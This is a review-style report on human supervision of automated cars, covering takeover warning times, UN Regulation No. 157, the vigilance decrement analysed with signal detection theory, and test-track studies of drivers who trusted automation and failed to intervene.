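A car could allow for the variation in takeover times by predicting how long its driver will need and timing the request accordingly. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find out how much extra time such a car should add to its prediction. In their simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds' warning before a collision scene. The experimenters varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. After each takeover, drivers rated their satisfaction and sense of risk, and stated how much more or less time they would have liked.

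None of the drivers crashed, and those with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently. Liang and colleagues conclude that this is about the best buffer length.

The experiment's design makes that hard to establish. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so only those who took over within 1 second had a 6-second buffer. The drivers with long buffers were the fast ones, and they may have done well because they were more skilled or because the road was empty. Heavier traffic did make braking harsher and satisfaction lower. The experiment also couldn't show what happens with a buffer of 8 or 10 seconds, because no driver could have one.

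Asking drivers how much time they want avoids part of this problem, and most wanted more than 7 seconds. The researchers derived a rule from those preferences. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver predicted to take 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and one predicted to take 5 seconds would get 10.30.

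Under this rule, a slightly slower driver can get almost a second less to take over. A predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds produces a budget of 9.35 seconds, while a prediction of 3.1 seconds produces only 8.40. A real system would need to smooth out this drop.

The adaptive budgets matched drivers' preferences better than the fixed 7 seconds, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a modest gain over a weak baseline, since drivers had already said 7 seconds was too short. A fixed 8 or 9 seconds would have been a harder test. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that no driver experienced an adaptive budget, because the comparison was made afterwards on paper. They also limit the idea to situations the car can detect in advance, because there is no time to allocate when another vehicle suddenly cuts in.

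### Warnings in stages

A car approaching its motorway exit can give notice well before the driver has to act. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers approached such exits. Some requests came in a single stage and others in three: information, then a warning, then a command to take over. With three-stage requests, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload. The drivers who benefited most included those who waited for the final command.

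People respond faster to a request they expect, which explains some of the gain in speed. The result for late responders is more useful, because these drivers apparently used the earlier stages to prepare before they touched the controls.

The interval between stages can also be too long. Liang and colleagues cite a test of two-stage warnings by J. Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind the meta-analysis of 129 studies). Drivers preferred a 7-second interval, which gave them enough time to understand the situation. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to their other task. Staging therefore seems to help when the first warning prompts drivers to start preparing, but less so if they then return to another task.

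### How many drivers would run out of time

A warning time that suits the average driver can be too short for many others, as Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues warn in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*. For example, older drivers who were reading in an experiment by Li and colleagues took a mean of 4.33 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds.

Suppose their times follow a log-normal distribution, so that the logarithm of the takeover time has a normal distribution. The spread of the logarithm is

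σ = √ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) ≈ 0.407

and its mean is

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.383.

The median takeover time is exp(1.383), or about 4.0 seconds. The 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale, at exp(1.383 + 1.645 × 0.407), or about 7.8 seconds. The same method gives the share of drivers who would not have acted by the end of each budget:

| Time budget | Share still to make a first input |
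|---|---|
| 5 s | 29% |
| 7 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 1% |
| 15 s | less than 0.1% |

The figures for the longer time budgets depend heavily on the assumed distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about 0.1% of drivers beyond 10 seconds, a tenth of the log-normal figure. An experiment with a few dozen people is too small to show which distribution is right for such slow responses.

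The table also counts only drivers who have made no input. If drivers need 4 seconds after their first input, as Li and colleagues' collision results suggest, then with a 10-second budget they must make that input within 6 seconds. About 16% of these drivers would take longer.

However, a driver who exceeds the time budget won't necessarily crash. The car may brake by itself, or there may be nothing to hit, as when the mapped road ends. The situation in this experiment was also not urgent, so some drivers probably took their time. In the meta-analysis of 129 studies, takeovers with no obstacle ahead took 59% longer than urgent ones. If urgency shortened every driver's time in that proportion, the share exceeding 7 seconds would fall from 8% to about 0.6%. The 8% is best read as the share of drivers who would not be ready in time when they had no reason to hurry.

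### What the rules require

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. It first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h on roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists.

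The regulation sets no single warning time. A takeover request must leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, and the details depend on the cause:

- **Planned events**, such as a motorway exit. The car must ask early enough that, if the driver never responds, it can stop before reaching the event.
- **Unplanned events**, such as roadworks or bad weather. The car must ask as soon as it detects them.
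- **Failures that affect the system's ability to meet the regulation.** The car must again ask immediately.

After the request, the car keeps driving. It must strengthen the warning within 4 seconds and add a vibration or another warning the driver can feel. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least 10 seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes and find somewhere safer. After a severe failure, the car may begin this manoeuvre at once.

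For a planned event, the driver gets well over 10 seconds. If the car holds 130 km/h for 10 seconds while waiting for the driver and then brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², it takes about 19 seconds and travels about 520 metres, so it has to issue its request at least that far ahead.

The 10-second minimum compares fairly well with the experiments. It is longer than the average takeover time plus buffer in Liang and colleagues' review, which total 8.65 seconds, and it matches the time they report Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers. It is shorter than Wu and colleagues' 15 seconds, and it would be too short for the slowest of the unhurried drivers in Eriksson's simulator, who took more than 20 seconds. About half of the older readers in the worked example would still be inactive after 4 seconds, when the stronger warning has to begin.

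In most of these experiments, a driver who did nothing would have hit the obstacle. Regulation No. 157, however, requires the car to handle obstacles itself while it is in control, including during a takeover request. In Gold and colleagues' 5-second condition, a car travelling at 120 km/h could have stopped before reaching the crash by braking steadily at 3.3 m/s² from the moment the crash came into view. If the driver of an approved car doesn't respond, the car is therefore more likely to stop in a motorway lane, which is also dangerous, than to hit whatever prompted the request.

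To reduce the chance of a slow takeover, the regulation also requires the car to check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If the car finds fewer than two such signs in 30 seconds, it warns the driver and must issue a takeover request within 15 more seconds. When it issues a request, it must also shut off entertainment on its built-in screens, though this doesn't stop the driver from using a phone or reading a magazine. Grabbing the wheel ends the automation only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example because the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors.

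All of these protections depend on the car knowing that it needs help, which it does not in a silent failure.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader, forthcoming regulation, the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, and on monitoring once the cars are in use. Applied to takeover requests, that approach would leave manufacturers to justify their time budgets with evidence like the experiments above.

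The new regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months from a United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. A separate proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from No. 157. No. 157 and its 10-second minimum still apply to these systems until at least the end of January 2027.

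## Why people miss more rare events the longer they watch

When automation fails without warning, the driver has to notice the failure. People who watch for rare events usually detect fewer of them as time passes, and much of the decline comes within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have reproduced it many times but still disagree about its cause. The cause matters to designers because a driver who has become reluctant to respond needs a different remedy from one whose mind has wandered.

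### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more signals the longer they watched, according to the review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test, a simplified version of the radar operator's job. Participants watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step.

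Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline usually ended after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. On very demanding tasks, it could begin within a few minutes.

The decline is usually moderate. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, compares results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70%, so observers were already missing about three signals in ten before they had time to tire. Detection in those two ended slightly above 50%, after 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

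Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so the messages some car makers rely on to keep drivers alert may not work either.

### Hazards in a simulated automated car

*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the same thing happens to people supervising a car. Its 22 participants (McWilliams and Ward, *Underload on the Road*, 2021) sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for road hazards. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning (Space Daily, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018). They also reacted more slowly to the hazards they did detect.

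In 2019 the same researchers published a follow-up with 60 drivers that tested whether a harder monitoring task would make detection worse. The simulated car drove through fog at 60 miles per hour, past a long series of junctions with a car waiting at each. Most of these cars had stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and participants had to press a button when they saw one that did. Each car was visible for a third of a second. Some drivers passed a car every two seconds and others every four. For half the drivers the cars alternated between left and right, and for the rest the side was random.

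DeLucia's university, Rice, reports that even in the first ten minutes, drivers' success rate at detecting dangerous cars was at best close to 88%. Accuracy then fell by 7% to 21% over the drive, mostly between the first and second ten-minute periods. Detection was worse when the cars came faster or when drivers couldn't predict which side they would be on.

The task was unusually hard in one respect, because a real driver would usually see a dangerously stopped car for much longer than a third of a second. Dangerous cars also appeared unusually often, every 38 or 75 seconds on average. By comparison, McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one automated car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles per hour.

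The drivers in the follow-up also pressed the button less often for cars that had stopped safely. These false alarms fell along with their hits, so the drivers may have become more reluctant to press the button as well as worse at seeing the danger.

### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

Signal detection theory distinguishes those two possibilities. It assumes that at every moment the observer has some evidence that something is wrong. The evidence is noisy, so a safe situation sometimes looks alarming and a dangerous one sometimes looks fine. On a graph, the evidence from normal moments forms a bell curve, and the evidence from failures forms a second, overlapping bell curve further to the right. The observer responds whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

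Two quantities then describe performance, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, and it measures the observer's response bias. If H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate, the standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

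where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution. A c of zero puts the cutoff halfway between the curves, and a higher c means that the observer demands more evidence.

The invented supervisor from the start of the report responded to 80% of failures and 2% of normal moments. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.02) is −2.054, d′ is 2.90 and c is 0.61. If an hour later the supervisor can tell failures from normal running as well as before but has raised the cutoff by 0.5, both z values drop by 0.5, to 0.342 and −2.554. The hit rate then falls to 63% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%.

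A loss of sensitivity or lapses in attention could produce the same fall in hits. During a lapse, the supervisor is daydreaming or dozing and would miss any event. The last row of this table assumes that the supervisor lapses 21% of the time and otherwise performs as well as at the start.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
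| Stricter criterion only | 63% | 0.5% | 2.90 | 1.11 |
| Lower sensitivity only | 63% | 6% | 1.90 | 0.61 |
| Lapses only | 63% | 1.6% | 2.49 | 0.91 |

The hit rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a learning system that records only the supervisor's responses to failures could not distinguish between them either. The false alarm rate helps, but lapses still distort the estimates. In the last row, the only change is that the supervisor was absent for a fifth of the time, yet the formulas would show a supervisor who had become both less sensitive and more cautious.

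A supervisor with a strict criterion will hesitate over a slight drift but will still respond to a lorry across the road, although the same supervisor may miss the lorry during a lapse in attention.

### The dispute over sensitivity

Researchers began applying signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s and immediately disagreed about why detection falls over time. *The vigilance decrement* describes two papers from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter about reporting signals as a watch went on, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became less sensitive. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, had reviewed dozens of experiments and sided mostly with Broadbent and Gregory. A stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the fall in detection, and often all of it.

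Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Drivers make that kind of comparison when they judge whether the car is closer to the kerb than usual, but not when they judge whether a wheel has crossed a painted line, because they can see the line.

Opinion shifted in 1995, when See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Measured sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from everything else, fell in the great majority of conditions, across many kinds of task. This became the main support for the view that long watches reduce sensitivity.

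Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed that view in 2016, arguing that most modern vigilance tasks are so easy or so short that people make hardly any false alarms, which makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer sees 100 normal events in each half of a session and makes no false alarms in either. The formula for d′ doesn't work with a false alarm rate of zero, so researchers commonly count half a false alarm instead of none, which gives a rate of 0.5% here. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 63%, the calculated d′ falls from 3.4 to 2.9. The observer may only have become stricter, but d′ still falls because the false alarm rate was already zero and couldn't fall along with the hit rate.

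To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers counted every word, sensitivity seemed to fall over time. When they counted only the animal names, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity held steady.

In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied that a shortage of false alarms distorts estimates of both sensitivity and the criterion, so it is no reason to attribute the decline to one rather than the other. They also considered the animal task unsuitable for studying vigilance, and pointed to the consistent losses of sensitivity in See and colleagues' analysis.

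Fraulini and colleagues are right that a measurement problem doesn't prove sensitivity stays constant. But if many of the studies See and colleagues analyzed had that problem, their analysis can't settle whether sensitivity falls. *The vigilance decrement* cites an experiment by Luna and colleagues in which measured sensitivity fell only among participants who started with hardly any false alarms, as Thomson and colleagues would expect.

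The choice of formula can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Some researchers replace d′ with an index called A′, which supposedly makes fewer assumptions. McCarley and colleagues showed in simulations that A′ falls when an observer's criterion moves away from neutral, even if sensitivity stays constant. Greenlee and colleagues used A′ in their 2019 follow-up and reported a fall in sensitivity, but their drivers' criterion was also becoming stricter, so some or all of that fall may be an artefact.

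In a 2022 comparison of automated and manual driving, Jalal Eddine and colleagues report that false alarms rose during the automated drive. This is harder to explain by a stricter criterion, which would have lowered them. False alarms stayed level in Greenlee and colleagues' first experiment, fell in the follow-up and rose in the third, even though all three used much the same task. Sensitivity may well decline in some drivers, but the pattern is not stable.

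### Testing with stronger and weaker signals

A hit rate and a false alarm rate are too few numbers to estimate sensitivity, criterion and lapses separately. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley describe a solution in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. The experimenter varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people respond at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve that rises with signal strength.

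Each explanation changes the curve differently. A stricter criterion moves it to the right, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top, because people sometimes miss even the strongest signals. The bottom of the curve depends on how often people guess "yes" when they haven't been paying attention.

McCarley and Yamani applied this method in 2021 to 99 young adults doing a visual task. Between the first and last parts of the task, participants' criterion became stricter, their sensitivity fell and they had more lapses. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez applied the method to existing data from 553 people doing a different task and found clear changes in criterion and lapses but not in sensitivity. They suggest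 that McCarley and Yamani's participants became less sensitive because they had to remember what a normal stimulus looked like and the memory faded, not because their eyesight got worse. A 2023 experiment by Gyles, McCarley and Yamani also found changes in criterion, lapses and guessing.

*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint, reports a tougher test in which 356 people judged whether two small marks were too far apart. The researchers added visual noise and set a pace of 40 judgements a minute, which should encourage a loss of sensitivity if one is possible. People became less willing to say the marks were too far apart and lapsed more often, but the statistical comparison gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed data from an earlier study that had found such a loss, and traced it to a poorly chosen statistical model.

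The larger and later studies therefore suggest that people miss more events because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one and because their attention lapses. Gyles and colleagues judge that the stricter criterion accounts for most of the fall in detection. However, participants in these studies looked at marks on a screen and did no driving task, so drivers who have to judge distances against a remembered norm could still lose sensitivity.

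Gyles and colleagues' own experiment was more like reading instruments in a control room. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit readings and judged whether the values were typical of a signal, which was present on a fifth of the trials. By the end, they lapsed more often and were less inclined to guess that a signal was present, but they also estimated the average reading more precisely. These changes were small and partly cancelled out, so overall performance hardly declined.

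### Too much work or too little

Researchers disagree about what changes during a watch and why. According to the overload account, also called resource theory, close monitoring is hard work that uses up mental capacity faster than a person can restore it. According to the underload account, monitoring gives people so little to do that their attention drifts.

Overload and underload explanations of why detection declines lead to opposite advice. If drivers are overloaded, a harder monitoring task should speed up the decline, and the remedy is rest or an easier task. If they are underloaded, having more to do should help.

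Greenlee and colleagues designed their 2019 follow-up to test the two explanations against each other, and concluded in favour of overload. Drivers detected fewer hazards in the harder conditions, and they rated the work as demanding and stressful. However, people will miss more of almost anything if it comes faster and in unpredictable places, whether or not they are running out of mental capacity. A better test of overload is whether detection declines more steeply over time when the task is harder. On average it did, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With only 15 drivers in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

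Comparisons with manual driving point towards underload. Drivers tend to rate automated driving as less work, and McWilliams and Ward found that drivers in several studies responded more slowly to emergencies when using automation than when driving by hand. In a simulator study by Jalal Eddine and colleagues, 27 people were more likely to look at roadside billboards, and to recognise them afterwards, when the automation was on, so they evidently had attention to spare. However, steering also keeps a driver's eyes on the road, so manual driving may help for reasons other than the amount of work.

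Older experiments on complicated displays gave contradictory results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one by Harry Jerison in which people monitored three displays at once and began to miss more signals almost immediately. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours, and their detection rate fell little or not at all, although they missed many signals throughout.

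McWilliams and Ward describe two possible mechanisms behind underload. In passive fatigue, a dull task gradually wears down the driver's ability to pay attention. In mind-wandering, the driver starts thinking about something else. The two are hard to separate because researchers attribute the same signs, such as slower responses and more frequent blinking, to both. They may also occur together. Resource-control theory combines elements of both, proposing that mental capacity stays constant while people gradually lose control over how they use it.

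Drifting attention fits the evidence on lapses better than exhaustion does. It also fits Mackworth's finding that a telephone call restored people's performance, even though the call gave them something else to do. Overload remains plausible for tasks like Greenlee and colleagues', in which people had to judge a new car every two seconds, but an empty motorway is far less demanding.

### How rarity lowers detection

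People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even without a long watch. Researchers who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, call this the low-prevalence effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked at rows of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms, as they would with a stricter criterion.

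Becoming stricter is a sensible response to rarity. If almost every moment is normal, an ambiguous sign of trouble is probably nothing. For an observer who wants to make as few errors as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of moments at which there really is a failure. The following figures apply this to the supervisor with a d′ of 2.90, who in this case never tires and never lapses.

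| Share of moments with a failure | Best criterion | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 75% |
| 1% | 1.59 | 44% |
| 0.1% | 2.39 | 17% |

This supervisor makes the fewest possible errors and still misses five failures in six when failures are rarest. But minimizing the number of errors treats a crash and a needless tap on the brake as equally bad, which nobody supervising a car should do. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the odds inside the logarithm shrink by a factor of 100, the best criterion for the rarest failures becomes 0.79, and the hit rate rises to 74%. A supervisor who has never seen a failure may not feel strongly how much worse a miss is.

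Rarity may also explain part of the decline over time. People often begin a session expecting more signals than they will get, and as they learn the true rate, they need stronger evidence before they report one. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this as a major cause of the shift in criterion. The training in Greenlee and colleagues' follow-up would have encouraged this shift, because 10% of the cars in the practice drive had stopped dangerously, compared with 5.3% in the main drive. Some of the apparent fatigue in the first twenty minutes may therefore be the result of people learning how rare the signals are.

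The same reasoning suggests adding artificial targets so that signals are no longer rare. Airport baggage scanners do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Laboratory results give some reason to expect a benefit. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals were rare in the later test. Because the system can detect which artificial targets a person missed, it can also give feedback, which was one of the things that helped in Mackworth's experiments.

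If artificial targets work by making people more willing to report a target, they will also produce more false alarms. That may be acceptable at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a bag, but it is more worrying on a motorway, where it could mean braking hard for no reason. Artificial targets also have to resemble real events. A car can't safely stage a near-collision every few minutes, and a driver who learns to press a button when a light flashes has no reason to expect the steering to fail. The flashing light might still prevent daydreaming. McWilliams and Ward suggest that the detection tasks in driving experiments may keep drivers alert, which would help explain why some of those experiments find no decline.

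### From the simulator to the road

Only 2 of the 20 papers that McWilliams and Ward reviewed used real roads. In one, 22 people drove on a motorway and pressed a button whenever they felt a small vibration. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving by hand, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive.

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues later ran a broader test, reported in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with partial automation, while the researchers recorded response times to a detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo. The researchers attribute the differences between cars to the design of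 the controls and displays.

This is good evidence that some decline occurs outside the simulator. But responding to an experimenter's signal is only a proxy for noticing that the car has made a mistake, because drivers already know the signal calls for a response but have to recognize a silent failure before they can respond to it.

Results were weaker when drivers had to spot something on the road. McWilliams and Ward describe two simulator studies, one in which people watched for a particular billboard and one in which they watched for red cars. Response times did not slow significantly in either study, but other measures in both showed signs of declining vigilance.

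In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch between how tired drivers were and how well they performed. Twenty-eight people each spent an hour driving a simulated car by hand at night and another hour supervising it under partial automation. As in Greenlee and colleagues' experiments, they had to press a button for cars parked partly in their lane. Sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a camera tracked their eyes.

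The drivers were getting tired. Brain rhythms associated with fatigue grew stronger over the hour in both manual and automated driving. Under automation, these rhythms were stronger overall and drivers' eyes were closed for more of the time. On a seven-point scale, average sleepiness rose from 2.6 before the drives to 4.3 after manual driving and 4.7 after automated driving.

Despite this, they responded correctly about 99% of the time in both conditions, and time on the road had no overall effect on how fast they responded. Under automation, drivers at first responded slightly faster than when driving by hand, but by the third ten-minute period their responses had slowed to about the same speed. The evidence that the pattern differed between conditions was borderline (p = 0.047), and response times did not differ reliably between conditions in any single period.

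The hazards were much easier to catch than those in Greenlee and colleagues' study. Each parked car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, about ten times as long, so a driver could daydream for two seconds and still press the button. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. A tired supervisor may therefore notice a stationary car on a clear road but miss a child who steps out from behind a van. Accuracy of 99% also left almost no room for a decline to show, so the experiment is weak evidence that drivers can supervise safely for an hour.

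## When drivers see a hazard and still do not act

A driver who notices an object in the lane still has to judge whether the car will deal with it. Some drivers judge wrongly and watch the object until they hit it. Paying closer attention would be of limited help to them, because they are waiting for the car to brake.

### The Volvo test-track experiments

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees in three experiments on a Swedish test track. Each participant sat in a car that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled lead car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. The automation drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the lead car swerved around a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, which left the participant about 3 seconds, or 60 metres, to avoid it. Participants could also glimpse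 the object from about 11 seconds away, as they came over a crest, before the lead car hid it again.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people they would ride in a "self-driving car" and should supervise it. This car braked by itself 2 seconds from the object, so nobody crashed, but only one person had started steering by then. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one stared at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the object appeared and pressed the accelerator when a test leader afterwards asked them to brake.

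The other 76 drivers had more preparation, and their car did not brake for the object. All of them got a reminder if they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a manual about the car's limits. The remaining 60 took a half-hour class, where they learned that the car would not detect objects on the road and watched a video of what to do. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

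| Preparation | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, gaze reminders | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class, gaze reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class, gaze reminders | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class, gaze and hands reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class, gaze and hands reminders | Car | 5 of 15 |

Across all groups, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The groups are too small to rank by crash rate, but none had a rate close to zero. One driver had been about to steer but expected the car to avoid the bag. Of the 16 who crashed after taking the class, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene.

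The 28% crash rate is a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on a motorway. A safety driver sat in the back, the targets were soft, and some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting one probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two drivers said they had chosen not to intervene. The participants also worked for the company that made the car, which may have raised their trust in it.

### Trust and the delay before acting

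Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed their reactions. They compared drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object with those who reported low trust, leaving out four whose trust fell in between. The times are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the object.

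| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Start of steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the trusting drivers took longer to act. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, around half never steered, and none braked.

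However, drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an inflatable car may explain the crash by saying they trusted the automation, so the rating may partly reflect the crash. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. Trust also can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

A driver who waits for proof that the automation has failed will usually get it too late. From 70 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop. It covers that distance in 1.2 seconds at full speed, so the driver has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before reaching the object. In the first experiment, the automation braked at 2 seconds. A driver who expected it to brake then would have 0.8 seconds to notice that it hadn't and press the pedal. Swerving can work slightly later than braking.

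Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, used data from 54 participants to look for warning signs in the half hour before the object appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they seldom looked at the road ahead, kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, or were slow to look up after a reminder. The first two signs are compatible because a driver can disengage either by looking elsewhere or by staring ahead without thinking about driving. An algorithm that combined all three signs identified the drivers who crashed with high accuracy. Because the study covered so few drivers and only one type of hazard, the algorithm would need testing on new people before anyone relied on it.

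The drivers who crashed may not all have been fully attentive. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road during the drive. Among the drivers who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Nearly everyone was looking ahead for the final 2 seconds, but some may have understood less of what was happening by then.

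### The same hazard after a takeover request

None of the 76 drivers received a warning about the object. In *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the inflatable-car scenario with a system that did warn drivers. Their 33 drivers did not have to supervise and could bring a phone or a magazine. A takeover request sounded 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the object. To take over, drivers held down two buttons on the steering wheel, and a voice then told them to drive the car.

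None of them crashed, and neither did another 15 drivers who steered by hand while adaptive cruise control managed their speed, so the object was evidently not too hard to avoid. In the earlier experiments, 8 of the 30 supervising drivers who met the inflatable car had hit it. If drivers who steered for themselves crashed at that rate, the chance of no crashes among 15 would be about 1%.

People who had been free to read therefore did better than people who had been told to watch the road. The request probably helped by removing any doubt about who was driving. It also gave drivers time to take the wheel and switch off the automation before the object came into view, so they were in much the same position as someone driving by hand. Pipkorn's thesis, *The automation effect* (2020), describes another test-track experiment in which every driver who received a request avoided the hazard, but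 automation that fails silently cannot issue one.

### Complacency and past reliability

Researchers use "complacency" for the tendency to check automation less because it has worked well so far. This behaviour can be sensible, though the word suggests laziness. Checking takes attention that a person could use for something else, and someone who has checked a hundred times and found nothing has a reason to check less often.

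The classic experiment is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants did two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulator while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to catch any faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either 56% or 88%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied.

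In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and the poor detection disappeared. Evidently they had been able to catch the faults earlier but had shifted their attention to the other tasks. Automation whose performance varies may hold people's attention better than automation that performs steadily, but people would not want a car that worked that way.

Automation in cars fails far less often than it did in that simulator. The Volvo drivers also had nothing else to do, so competition between tasks doesn't explain why 21 of them crashed. They seem to have inferred too much from how the car had performed so far. One explained that the car had been braking for the lead car, so it would surely brake for an obstacle directly ahead. Half an hour of following a moving vehicle is weak evidence about how a car will handle a stationary one.

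Trusting the automation also saves drivers effort. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos and reported a lower workload than drivers with low trust, who scanned the road more often. Drivers who are told to trust the car less are therefore being asked to give up some of the comfort they bought it for.

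In the second Volvo experiment, 5 of the 16 drivers hit the bag even though they had experienced a failure 15 minutes earlier, when the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 did not steer back during that drift. If a driver did nothing, the car eventually returned to its lane by itself, which may have taught some drivers that it would always recover.

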